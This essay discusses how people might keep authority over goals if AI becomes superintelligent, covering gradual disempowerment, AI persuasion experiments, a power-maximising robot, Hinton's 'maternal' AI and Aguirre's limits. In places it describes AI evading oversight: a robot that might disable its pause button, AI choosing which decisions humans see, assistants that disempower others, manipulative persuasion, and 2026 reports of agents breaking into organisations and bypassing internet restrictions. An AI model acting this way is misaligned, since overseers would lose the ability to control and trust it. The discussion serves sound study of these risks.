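Musk has suggested a role of roughly this kind. In May 2024 he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that a benign scenario was about 80% likely and that the real question in it would be whether life had meaning. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he then added, "There's perhaps still a role for humans in that we give AI meaning." He compared people to the limbic system, which he associates with instincts and feelings, and AI to the cortex, which thinks and plans, and said the cortex is constantly trying to make the limbic system happy. CNN's *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs* (2024) adds that he called Banks's Culture novels, whose human characters, in Yudkowsky's view, need to be needed, "the best envisioning of a future AI".

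In Musk's comparison, the limbic system produces desires but doesn't control what people do. The cortex often overrides those desires, as when someone on a diet walks past a bakery. A baby gives her parents' days a purpose, and a house cat may do the same for a lonely owner, but neither has authority over the household. If people only supply desires for AI to satisfy, they are still in the position of Musk's cat. To have authority, they must also be able to refuse what AI offers and change their minds, and AI must comply.

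Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want people to have authority in this fuller sense. They believe humanity should choose its own future. They define the "will of humanity" as everyone's considered preferences across all possible futures, and they propose to collect it through organised deliberation, which AI could make faster and better. For decisions that affect only one place, they would consult only the people there. Governments, companies and eventually superintelligent AI would then act on the results.

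They don't say how to combine everyone's preferences, which is a large gap. Suppose the town splits into three equal groups. The first likes the wall best, then putting the houses on stilts, then moving inland. The second prefers stilts, then moving, then the wall. The third prefers moving, then the wall, then stilts. Two-thirds of residents prefer the wall to stilts, two-thirds prefer stilts to moving, and two-thirds prefer moving to the wall. If the town votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, any of the three can win, depending on which pair comes first. An AI that set the order of the votes could therefore choose the goal, even if it counted every preference faithfully.

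### What people would decide

People who want to keep human authority over goals have imagined several arrangements. Each would give people different things to do, and they could be combined.

Some people would put off every permanent choice, perhaps for a very long time, until humanity had thought much harder about what it wants. Their main reason is that moral views which seemed obvious a century ago often look monstrous now, so today's views may be just as wrong. Meanwhile, people would argue, study, try out different ways of living and abandon those that went badly. AI could help by forecasting consequences and finding flaws in arguments. This would give people plenty of important work to do. But keeping the world safe for so long might itself require permanent choices that were supposed to wait, such as how to set up a world government or who may settle other planets. Somebody would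 also have to decide when people had reflected enough.

Others doubt that humanity will ever agree on common goals and would let separate communities govern themselves. Everyone would have exit rights, a guaranteed ability to leave and live under another community's rules. People would sit on councils, write laws, argue with their neighbours and sometimes move away. One person's vote or speech can change the outcome in a town of four thousand, but hardly ever among eight billion people. Exit rights also protect people from domination, since a community that treats its members badly may lose them.

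But someone has to make sure communities let their members leave, and no one can leave the authority of whoever does that. Governments do it now. Among superintelligent systems, perhaps only another superintelligence could. A community could also raise its children never to want to leave, and protecting those children would mean interfering with how the community lived. Even if everyone were free to leave, communities that handed their decisions to AI might grow so much faster than the others that people would soon have few other kinds of community to choose from.

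A third arrangement would give people full control of a fixed share of resources, such as the Earth or the solar system, and leave the rest of the universe to AI. Many might find that enough, because someone who wants a family, a garden and somewhere to worship has no use for a distant galaxy. People could strike this bargain, as supporters sometimes call it, only while they could still refuse to build the AI. Afterwards they would have to rely on the AI to keep its word. If they understood its motives well enough to be sure it would, they could probably have built an AI that shared their aims in the first place. In a benign scenario the AI would keep the agreement, but people would have little say over the boundary of their share.

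Finally, AI might infer what people value and act on it without waiting for instructions. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes strongly agreed, and would stop if it found no agreement. In a less centralised version, each person would have an AI that worked out their wishes and bargained with other people's AIs.

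The better an AI became at inferring what people want, the less people would have to do. An AI that doesn't know whether the residents care more about the harbour or the beach has to ask them, but one that has worked it out from years of their conversations can start building without any further input. Yudkowsky meant his process to be only a beginning, after which humanity would move on to whatever it wanted next. But an AI that could work out what humanity wants now could presumably also work out what it would want next.

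An AI that had learned how much people value making their own decisions would still wait for the town to vote. Inferring values could then lead back to self-governing communities or to a long reflection. People would have plenty to decide, as long as AI continued to infer that they wanted to decide.

### Laws that people can follow

Any of these arrangements would need laws, and AI may come to write them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to make contracts, bring lawsuits, and draft, interpret and enforce legislation. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written.

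Kolt describes several ways people could lose control of law even if they never gave up the right to make it. AI could produce new rules faster than anyone could learn them, or write court opinions whose reasoning no human could follow. It could set standards that people cannot meet, such as guarding against more risks than anyone could comprehend. It could also adjust the rules to each situation in real time, which Kolt thinks would make them an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law.

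AI could cause problems by enforcing laws too well. Police miss most minor offences, and people rely on that more than they admit. If AI caught every offence, civil disobedience would become nearly impossible, and people who wanted to challenge an unjust law might be punished before they could make their case. This could happen even with a benign AI if a legislature asked it to make the laws effective.

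AI would also have helped to write the laws that people used to control it. Kolt's example is the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors and says they often wrote the first draft. Kolt calls the risk that people will lose their place in the legal system "legal disempowerment", and he expects that in the longer run humans and AI may shape the law together.

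Working with AI needn't end human authority. Members of parliament already vote on bills that civil servants have drafted, and few of them could have written the bills themselves. A legislature could insist on short, readable laws, publish them a year before they took effect and leave some enforcement to fallible humans. It could do all this without matching AI's intelligence, but it would have to accept being slower than a government that didn't take these steps.

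### The price of waiting for approval

Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a product, with 90 days of work and 10 days in which managers decide whether to approve it. AI then makes the work 100 times faster, so that it takes 0.9 days. If the managers still take 10 days, the whole process takes 10.9 days:

100 / (10 + 0.9) ≈ 9.2

The company is about 9 times faster than before. A rival that also lets AI do the approving, at the same speed as the other work, takes one day, which is 100 times faster than the original process. Better AI can't close the gap, because the first company would still need 10 days for approvals even if the work took no time. Its managers' approvals used to take a tenth of the total time and now take more than nine-tenths, so anyone trying to save time will start there.

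In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that pressures like this could end human influence through many small handovers, without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states now serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaced that work, the systems would no longer depend on people, and people would be less able to steer them because they would have less to bargain with.

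Roughly 60% of America's economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Someone can buy a coffee because many people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because the customer has wages to pay them. If AI took over the work, people would lose their wages, and unless governments redistributed the gains, companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. Companies that closely supervised their AI would also lose business to those that gave it more freedom.

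In culture, AI would produce more of the art, stories and companionship through which people form their ideas. People would then have less influence over what the next generation admired or believed. In politics, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Even brutal governments in the past depended on people, which limited how badly they could treat everyone, but AI could remove that limit.

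Trouble in one of these areas would make the others harder to repair. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford land, energy or food, which a benign scenario rules out. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever while the economy increasingly serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. This could happen in a benign scenario, and it is close to what people mean when they say humans will be bystanders. Kulveit and his co-authors offer some proposals but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend won't be enough. Even if every company's AI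 did what the company wanted, companies could still be under pressure to dismiss the people who supervised it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that people won't simply watch this happen. He objects that such scenarios include the pressures that speed up the loss of influence but leave out those that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changing attitudes to AI. Beliefs about a technology can change its effects, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before superintelligence arrives. This is a useful correction to forecasts that treat the public as passive. Jedlička makes resistance look likely, but he doesn't show that it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, and they explain why that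 might not work.

People can also keep authority over goals without approving everything. If the managers looked at only one decision in every hundred, their part would take a tenth of a day and the company would be as fast as its rival. They would be as busy as before, because the company would get through a hundred times as many products, but whether they were still in charge would depend on which decisions they saw. If they saw the ones that fixed what the company was for, they might have given up very little. If AI chose what to show them, it could leave out the decision they would have refused.

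Competition also matters less when everyone has to wait for human approval. If the law required it for certain decisions, no company would lose business to a domestic rival by obeying, just as builders don't lose work by waiting for the same safety inspector. Applying the same rule across countries would take a treaty. AI could make one easier to reach by finding terms both sides preferred and detecting cheating, but countries would still have to want it more than they wanted to get ahead.

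### Whose goals would they be?

Holding a vote on the sea wall preserves the residents' authority only if they make up their own minds, and AI has become very good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of persuader they had, and measured each persuader's effect against that of a chat unrelated to politics.

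| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and had done about eight hours of paid research. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching helped so little that the improvement may have been chance. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

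In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by nearly 7p, and talking to AI raised it by 21p.

AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached ones. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false.

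An honest AI wouldn't make false claims on purpose, but it would still choose which true ones to make. There may be hundreds of true things to tell a resident about sea walls, and 37 of them could make a good case for the wall while another 37 made a good case for moving. Even an AI with no position has to decide what to mention first. The AI in these experiments argued for whichever position the researchers gave it. If a similar AI talked to every resident before the vote, the result might depend heavily on who chose its position. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build such systems could gain a great deal of power simply by deciding what their AI will and won't argue for.

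People have never formed their goals in isolation. Parents, teachers and newspapers all influence them, and changing one's mind after learning something is part of thinking for oneself. The effects in the study also faded over time. When the researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders or any effect on donations. The participants were paid, and each had a single text conversation with a stranger, whereas someone they had known for decades might persuade them more than a champion debater would.

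The results suggest some practical protections. A town could require AI to argue at human speed, have one AI make the case for each option, and wait several months between the argument and the vote. But the delay would help only if the conversations stopped, and people who lived with AI would talk to it every day. Nobody has tested whether the effects of a year of such conversations would fade or would accumulate as the tiny nudges did in Mitelut and his co-authors' simulations. A long reflection would have the same problem on a larger scale, since it would consist mostly of conversations with AI about what to want.

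### Are people fit to decide?

Now suppose that nobody manipulates the residents. AI tells them exactly whose homes will flood if they build a shorter, cheaper wall that leaves the poorest streets outside it, and they vote for that wall.

Some people think cases like this are typical. They hold that humans aren't fit to run the world and never will be, and that the benefits of AI depend on limiting what people can do. An adult stops a toddler from playing with broken glass only until she is old enough to know better, but on this view adults have had thousands of years to become wiser and have made little progress. They credit much of the improvement in societies to courts and governments, which stop individuals from doing as they please. A superintelligence could do that job better than any government, and might leave people with more personal freedom as well. Giving people command of it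 would be far more dangerous, because a man who wanted revenge on a murderer could have him tortured for a thousand years.

One common reply is that handing power to AI still relies on human judgement, because humans have to build the AI and decide what it should value. People who are too foolish to govern would probably also choose a governor badly. This reply is strong today but weaker in a benign scenario, which assumes that people built the AI well.

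The comparison with courts is weaker, because people staff courts and can reform them. The history of government supports limiting the power of individuals, but it hardly supports taking power away from people altogether. The record of human judgement is also more mixed than the argument implies. People created the danger of nuclear war, but when a Soviet warning system reported in 1983 that American missiles were on their way, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

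Some who accept that people are currently unfit to run the world hope that humanity could grow into the role. AI would act as a guardian, preventing disasters and withdrawing as people became wiser. This would give people something to work towards, but the AI would have to judge when they were ready. Others would let AI act only with the agreement of several groups, such as ordinary people, people with enhanced minds and minds copied into computers. An AI that wanted their agreement might just try to persuade them all.

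The vote for the cheap wall shows bad values more than poor judgement, since the residents understood what they were doing. A constitution could prevent this without AI choosing the town's future. It could forbid a town to protect most of its residents by flooding the rest, and a court, or an AI that obeyed the constitution, could then block the wall. The residents would lose one option but could still choose between the harbour and the beach, or move inland. If people had written the constitution and could amend it, slowly and by a large majority, they would still have authority over their goals, even when it blocked something they wanted that year.

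Such limits work best for wrongs that people have already recognised, like leaving the poor to drown. Superintelligence would give people choices that no constitution's drafters had foreseen, such as whether to create a billion new minds that enjoyed obeying orders. A constitution could forbid anything new until people had debated it. Otherwise AI would have to judge which new choices were too terrible to allow, and each refusal would give it more say over which goals people could pursue.

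## Could AI be held back so that human effort still counts?

A constitution could also reserve some work for people. The town might let AI build the sea wall but leave building the new bandstand to residents who wanted to do it. An AI that could do everything might leave some things to people, or society might refuse to build AI that capable. Either way, people would do work that a machine could have done better, so somebody might have to accept a worse result.

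### Rules that people can use

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained about the humans' place in Banks's Culture, suggested in 2009 how a very powerful AI could help people without running their lives. His essay *Free to Optimize* begins with the principle that courts follow earlier judgments, even though later judges may know more. He explains that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and plan ahead.

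Help from other people rarely takes over anyone's life, because human helpers can't foresee or arrange everything. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence's help could be so strong that a person's choices no longer affected the result, or so reliable that the person stopped trying, as some heirs to large fortunes do.

Suppose an AI wants a woman to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. Her work made no difference to her total, even though she seems to have earned almost all of it herself. If she had been going to earn nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. Now suppose the AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. She ends up with $1,999,750, and every dollar she earned added to her total. The second AI therefore interferes less, although it gives her 4,000 times as much.

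Welfare systems have the same problem. A benefit that tops up everyone's income to a fixed level shrinks by a dollar for each dollar a poor person earns, whereas a grant to everyone doesn't. Yudkowsky thought the difference between his two AIs lay in how they reached their decisions. One of his readers proposed a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. That seems right, and nobody needs to look inside the AI to apply it.

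Yudkowsky proposes that AI improve the background rules of the world and then leave people alone. Gravity is the same for everyone, so people learn how it works and use it instead of praying to it to spare an aeroplane. A world with better rules would be "a nicer place to live, but free of meddling gods beyond that".

Another reader doubted that the rules people want could be as simple as gravity. A rule like "No child goes hungry" needs something to notice the child and decide what counts as hungry, so people would be dealing with a ruler again. Yudkowsky answered that judges are complicated too, yet people can predict them because they think in similar ways. He also wanted a body of law short enough for one person to read in a month. He admitted that a world containing minds cleverer than humans would be harder to predict.

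### An AI that maximises human power

Yudkowsky described his AI only in words. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give an AI a related aim in mathematical form. Their AI, which they call a robot, tries to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they actually have. The power of one person is

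W = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is her chance of reaching one of the possible goals if she tried for it. Like empowerment, the maximum information her actions can carry about later events, W is in bits. But it also allows for people making mistakes, and squaring the chances rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

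The robot then combines everyone's power into a single score for each moment:

U = −(2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …)^η

The robot's long-term aim is the expected total of U over time, with later moments counting slightly less. A larger ξ protects people with little power more, and a larger η discourages the robot from sacrificing one period to another. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, each contributes ½ to the sum in the brackets, which is then 1. Taking away one person's only choice raises that person's term to 1, so nothing the robot gives the other person can make up for it.

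This protection fails with three people, who start with a sum of 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's choice and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the robot counts as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general rule that the protection holds against gains to k other people if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. To stop the robot from taking one person's last choice to benefit everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33.

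In their very small simulation, a person on a grid is stuck behind a locked door and wants to reach a particular square. The robot doesn't know which one, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The 2026 paper leaves further testing for later, but it works out how such a robot should behave in other simple cases. The robot would make binding promises about how it will react, so that people can plan better. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot would ask her to confirm, which raises the chance that it eventually does what she meant from 90% to almost 99%.

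The formula counts what people can achieve, whoever does the work, so it doesn't build in the restraint Yudkowsky wanted, even though a robot that steps out of the way leaves the person to walk for herself. If the robot could carry her wherever she asked, more reliably than she could walk, it would score higher by offering to carry her. It would also cure her diseases, because a sick person can reach fewer goals. Such an AI would protect people's agency, but it wouldn't try to keep them needed. Heitzig and Potham say that making people less dependent on the robot would take an extra adjustment, such as having it assume that it might one day malfunction. It would then have a reason to teach people to manage without it.

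Another worry is that the robot would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, and might disable the pause button as well if it judged itself very helpful. Pettit would see it as a kindly master who had decided, for his servants' own good, that they couldn't dismiss him.

It also matters whose power an AI maximises. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that learned to increase one user's influence in a space shared with a second person, who had different goals. Depending on the set-up, the assistant reduced the second person's influence in 27 to 96% of randomly generated layouts. This was a side effect of arranging things to suit the user, as a manager's scheduling assistant might book all the good meeting rooms. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and changing an assistant's aim made a large difference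 even in the same layout.

### Mothers who never let go

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, would rather have AI care for people than take orders from them. He wants AI to have "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one. Evolution made the mother unable to bear the baby's crying, and she also cares about the baby. An AI with similar instincts could rewrite its code to remove them, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers wouldn't switch off theirs.

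He repeated the idea at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, saying people should think of AIs as their mothers, not their ridiculous assistants, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He admits he doesn't know how to build such an AI. *Entrepreneur* magazine quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

Whether this AI would leave anything for people to do depends on what kind of mother it would be. A good mother lets a toddler fall over while learning to walk, and hopes the child won't need her in twenty years. Hinton's comparison covers only a mother and her baby. His closest reference to independence is the statement, on a slide described in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, that the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited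 potential". An AI that wanted people to realise their potential would have a reason to let them try things and fail, but "rather limited" suggests that they would never become fully independent of it.

Hinton compares AI to a mother and people to her baby. He is mainly concerned with human survival, so it is a little unfair to criticize him for not explaining how people would become independent. Still, he overstates how much control a baby has. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. If people could influence AI only in the way a baby influences its mother, they would be well looked after but have very little authority.

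### What Aguirre would forbid

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes AI by its autonomy (how independently it acts), its generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and its intelligence (how well it does them). He would forbid, at least for now, systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. A superhuman chess program would be legal because it only plays chess. So would a brilliant general adviser, if it acted only under close human direction.

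Aguirre proposes four measures:

1. Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
2. Governments would set hard limits on both, and enforce them through the law and through security features in the chips.
3. Companies that built systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm they caused, even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems could be exempt.
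4. The more dangerous a system was, the more its makers would have to do to guarantee its safety before they built or released it.

He thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

Most of his reasons concern danger, but he also makes the bystander argument. Even if superintelligent AI treated people well, he writes, "the future would belong to it, not us". He thinks people could use what he calls Tool AI to transform medicine, science and education. In his view, it would make human experts more effective, whereas superintelligence would replace them. He doesn't permanently rule out more independent AI, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide on it deliberately.

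The limit on running AI may do the most to keep people involved. While solving the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's agents wrote far more than anyone could supervise. A cap on computing power would slow such systems down and give people more time to follow them, though governments would have to lower the cap as companies learned to do more with the same amount. People would still decide what AI tools were for, but the tools could make many skilled jobs unnecessary. A program that only read X-rays would be legal under these rules even if it was better than every radiologist, and patients would then not need a radiologist for that.

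Microsoft has promised AI that resembles Aguirre's Tool AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, describes AI that far exceeds people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but stays within limits and serves people. The large difference is that Microsoft would set its own limits and could change them.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. It lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment among its concerns, as well as extinction. Hinton has joined the call for a ban, although BetaKit reports that he considers more powerful AI inevitable. In a benign scenario, scientists could agree that superintelligence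 was safe, and the public could still refuse it because people didn't want to become bystanders, but they would have to decide which of its benefits they were willing to give up.

### The withheld cure

Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. If an AI could end it in one year but left the task to human researchers who took twenty, the extra nineteen years would bring more than 11 million deaths at the current rate. Even if the delay gave ten thousand scientists fulfilling careers, more than a thousand people would have died for each career.

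One objection to holding AI back for the sake of human purpose is that it could delay cures people need. Yudkowsky accepts this objection. He wants to steer his own life, but he writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded. Researchers should agree with him. A scientist who works on malaria because she wants children to live has every reason to want a cure from AI, and if she would rather the children waited, she has lost sight of why she does the work.

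Someone might reply that much more is at stake than feeling useful. People have died for their country's independence, and perhaps humanity's independence from AI is worth some lives too. But many of those people chose the risk, and a child with malaria didn't. Accepting a cure also doesn't require anyone to give up self-government, since a town that accepts a vaccine still runs its own schools. Kulveit and colleagues fear that many small handovers could add up to a loss of influence. That is a good reason to be careful about handing over decisions, but people can accept a vaccine without handing over any.

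The objection applies less directly to a ban on building superintelligence, because nobody yet has a cure to withhold. Aguirre also argues that tools could deliver the medical benefits. If he is wrong, people will die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured, though nobody will be able to identify those people.

Safety can justify holding AI back even when the delay causes deaths. Hinton puts the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within thirty years at somewhat less than 15%. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, about seven times as many as the delay in curing malaria would cause. But if AI is benign, that danger is gone, and the only reason left for a ban is to keep a role for people, which is a far weaker reason to let anyone die.

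### When AI could reasonably stand back

The objection doesn't apply to the bandstand, because if the residents build it themselves and the roof leaks, the only harm is that the band gets wet. Holding AI back is easiest to defend when little depends on the result and the people who would be worse off have agreed to it. For instance, a novelist can tell her AI not to suggest a better ending, because only her own book would be worse.

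Holding AI back from even minor problems can do harm that adds up. If curing the common cold were left to human scientists, people would keep catching colds in the meantime. Adults catch two or three a year, each lasting about a week, which comes to about a year of illness per adult over twenty years. Colds can also be dangerous for people with weak lungs. Pure mathematics is a better field to leave to humans. An AI could announce that it had solved a famous problem but keep the proof sealed. Mathematicians could then still work on the problem themselves, and an engineer who needed the answer could open the proof.

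Consent is harder to get when a group decides. A town might vote to have only human ambulance dispatchers because residents respect the job and know the people who do it. If this makes ambulances four minutes slower, a man who voted against the plan and then has a heart attack hasn't agreed to the delay. The town could let him choose the AI dispatcher, but it couldn't let each resident choose how a shared bandstand is built. Nor can parents agree to a worse treatment for their daughter's leukaemia so that her doctors feel needed.

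Learning can justify some risk to other people, as it already does in medicine. Patients let junior doctors treat them under a senior colleague's supervision, because without that practice there would soon be no experienced doctors. AI could make this much safer. During a colonoscopy, it could show nothing while the doctor searched, then mark anything she had missed before she finished. The procedure would take only a few minutes longer, and the doctor would still have to search carefully. This would preserve her skill, but it wouldn't make her needed, since the AI would have found every adenoma she did. If nobody would ever have to rely on her skill, the patient might reasonably question the need for the extra minutes.

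### Is the challenge real if help is always available?

A rope keeps a climber from dying if she slips, but she still has to climb to reach the top. Similarly, an AI that would rescue her from a blizzard could still let her fail at the climb. An AI would ruin the challenge if it made sure she reached the summit, by secretly warming the weather or improving her grip, because she would then get there however badly she climbed.

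The AI would have to let people fail, and people would have to believe that it would do so. Yudkowsky considers whether an AI could pretend it wouldn't help, then help anyway when things got bad. He remarks that this "didn't work too well" for the Federal Reserve chairmen Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he thinks people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. An honest AI could tell people in advance what it would and wouldn't do, as Heitzig and Potham's robot has reason to do.

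A benign AI couldn't credibly promise to let people die, though. If a village had to bring in the harvest or starve, everybody would know the AI would feed them in the end. People could therefore have real challenges only where failure was bearable, which is also where holding AI back is easiest to defend. They could lose a match, write a bad novel or fail for ten years to prove a theorem. That leaves plenty of room for games and other artificial purposes, but nobody's effort would be needed to keep other people alive.

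### What the companies paused for in 2026

AI companies did hold back in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It stopped more work in September after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) says the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authority. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, halted outside tests of their hacking abilities.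 It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

None of the reasons given for these pauses was that people should have more to do. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. According to Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja* (2026), he told CNBC that this sometimes means not starting to train a model, and that OpenAI has to be able to show with great confidence that its systems are safe. Soon afterwards he said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits of AI and for letting people decide how to use it.

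The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks when it is frightened enough, but they are little evidence of whether anyone could hold AI back for decades to protect a human role. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its safeguards, so its reason for stopping would weaken as AI became safer and disappear in a benign scenario. Every country able to build the AI would also have to agree to a permanent limit, since any that refused could pull ahead.

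Smaller limits on AI don't need a treaty. Chess players already ban computers from their tournaments, and a school could do the same in its workshop. A town could also choose to build its bandstand without AI. If the next town used AI, it would get a better bandstand sooner, but it wouldn't put anyone else out of business.
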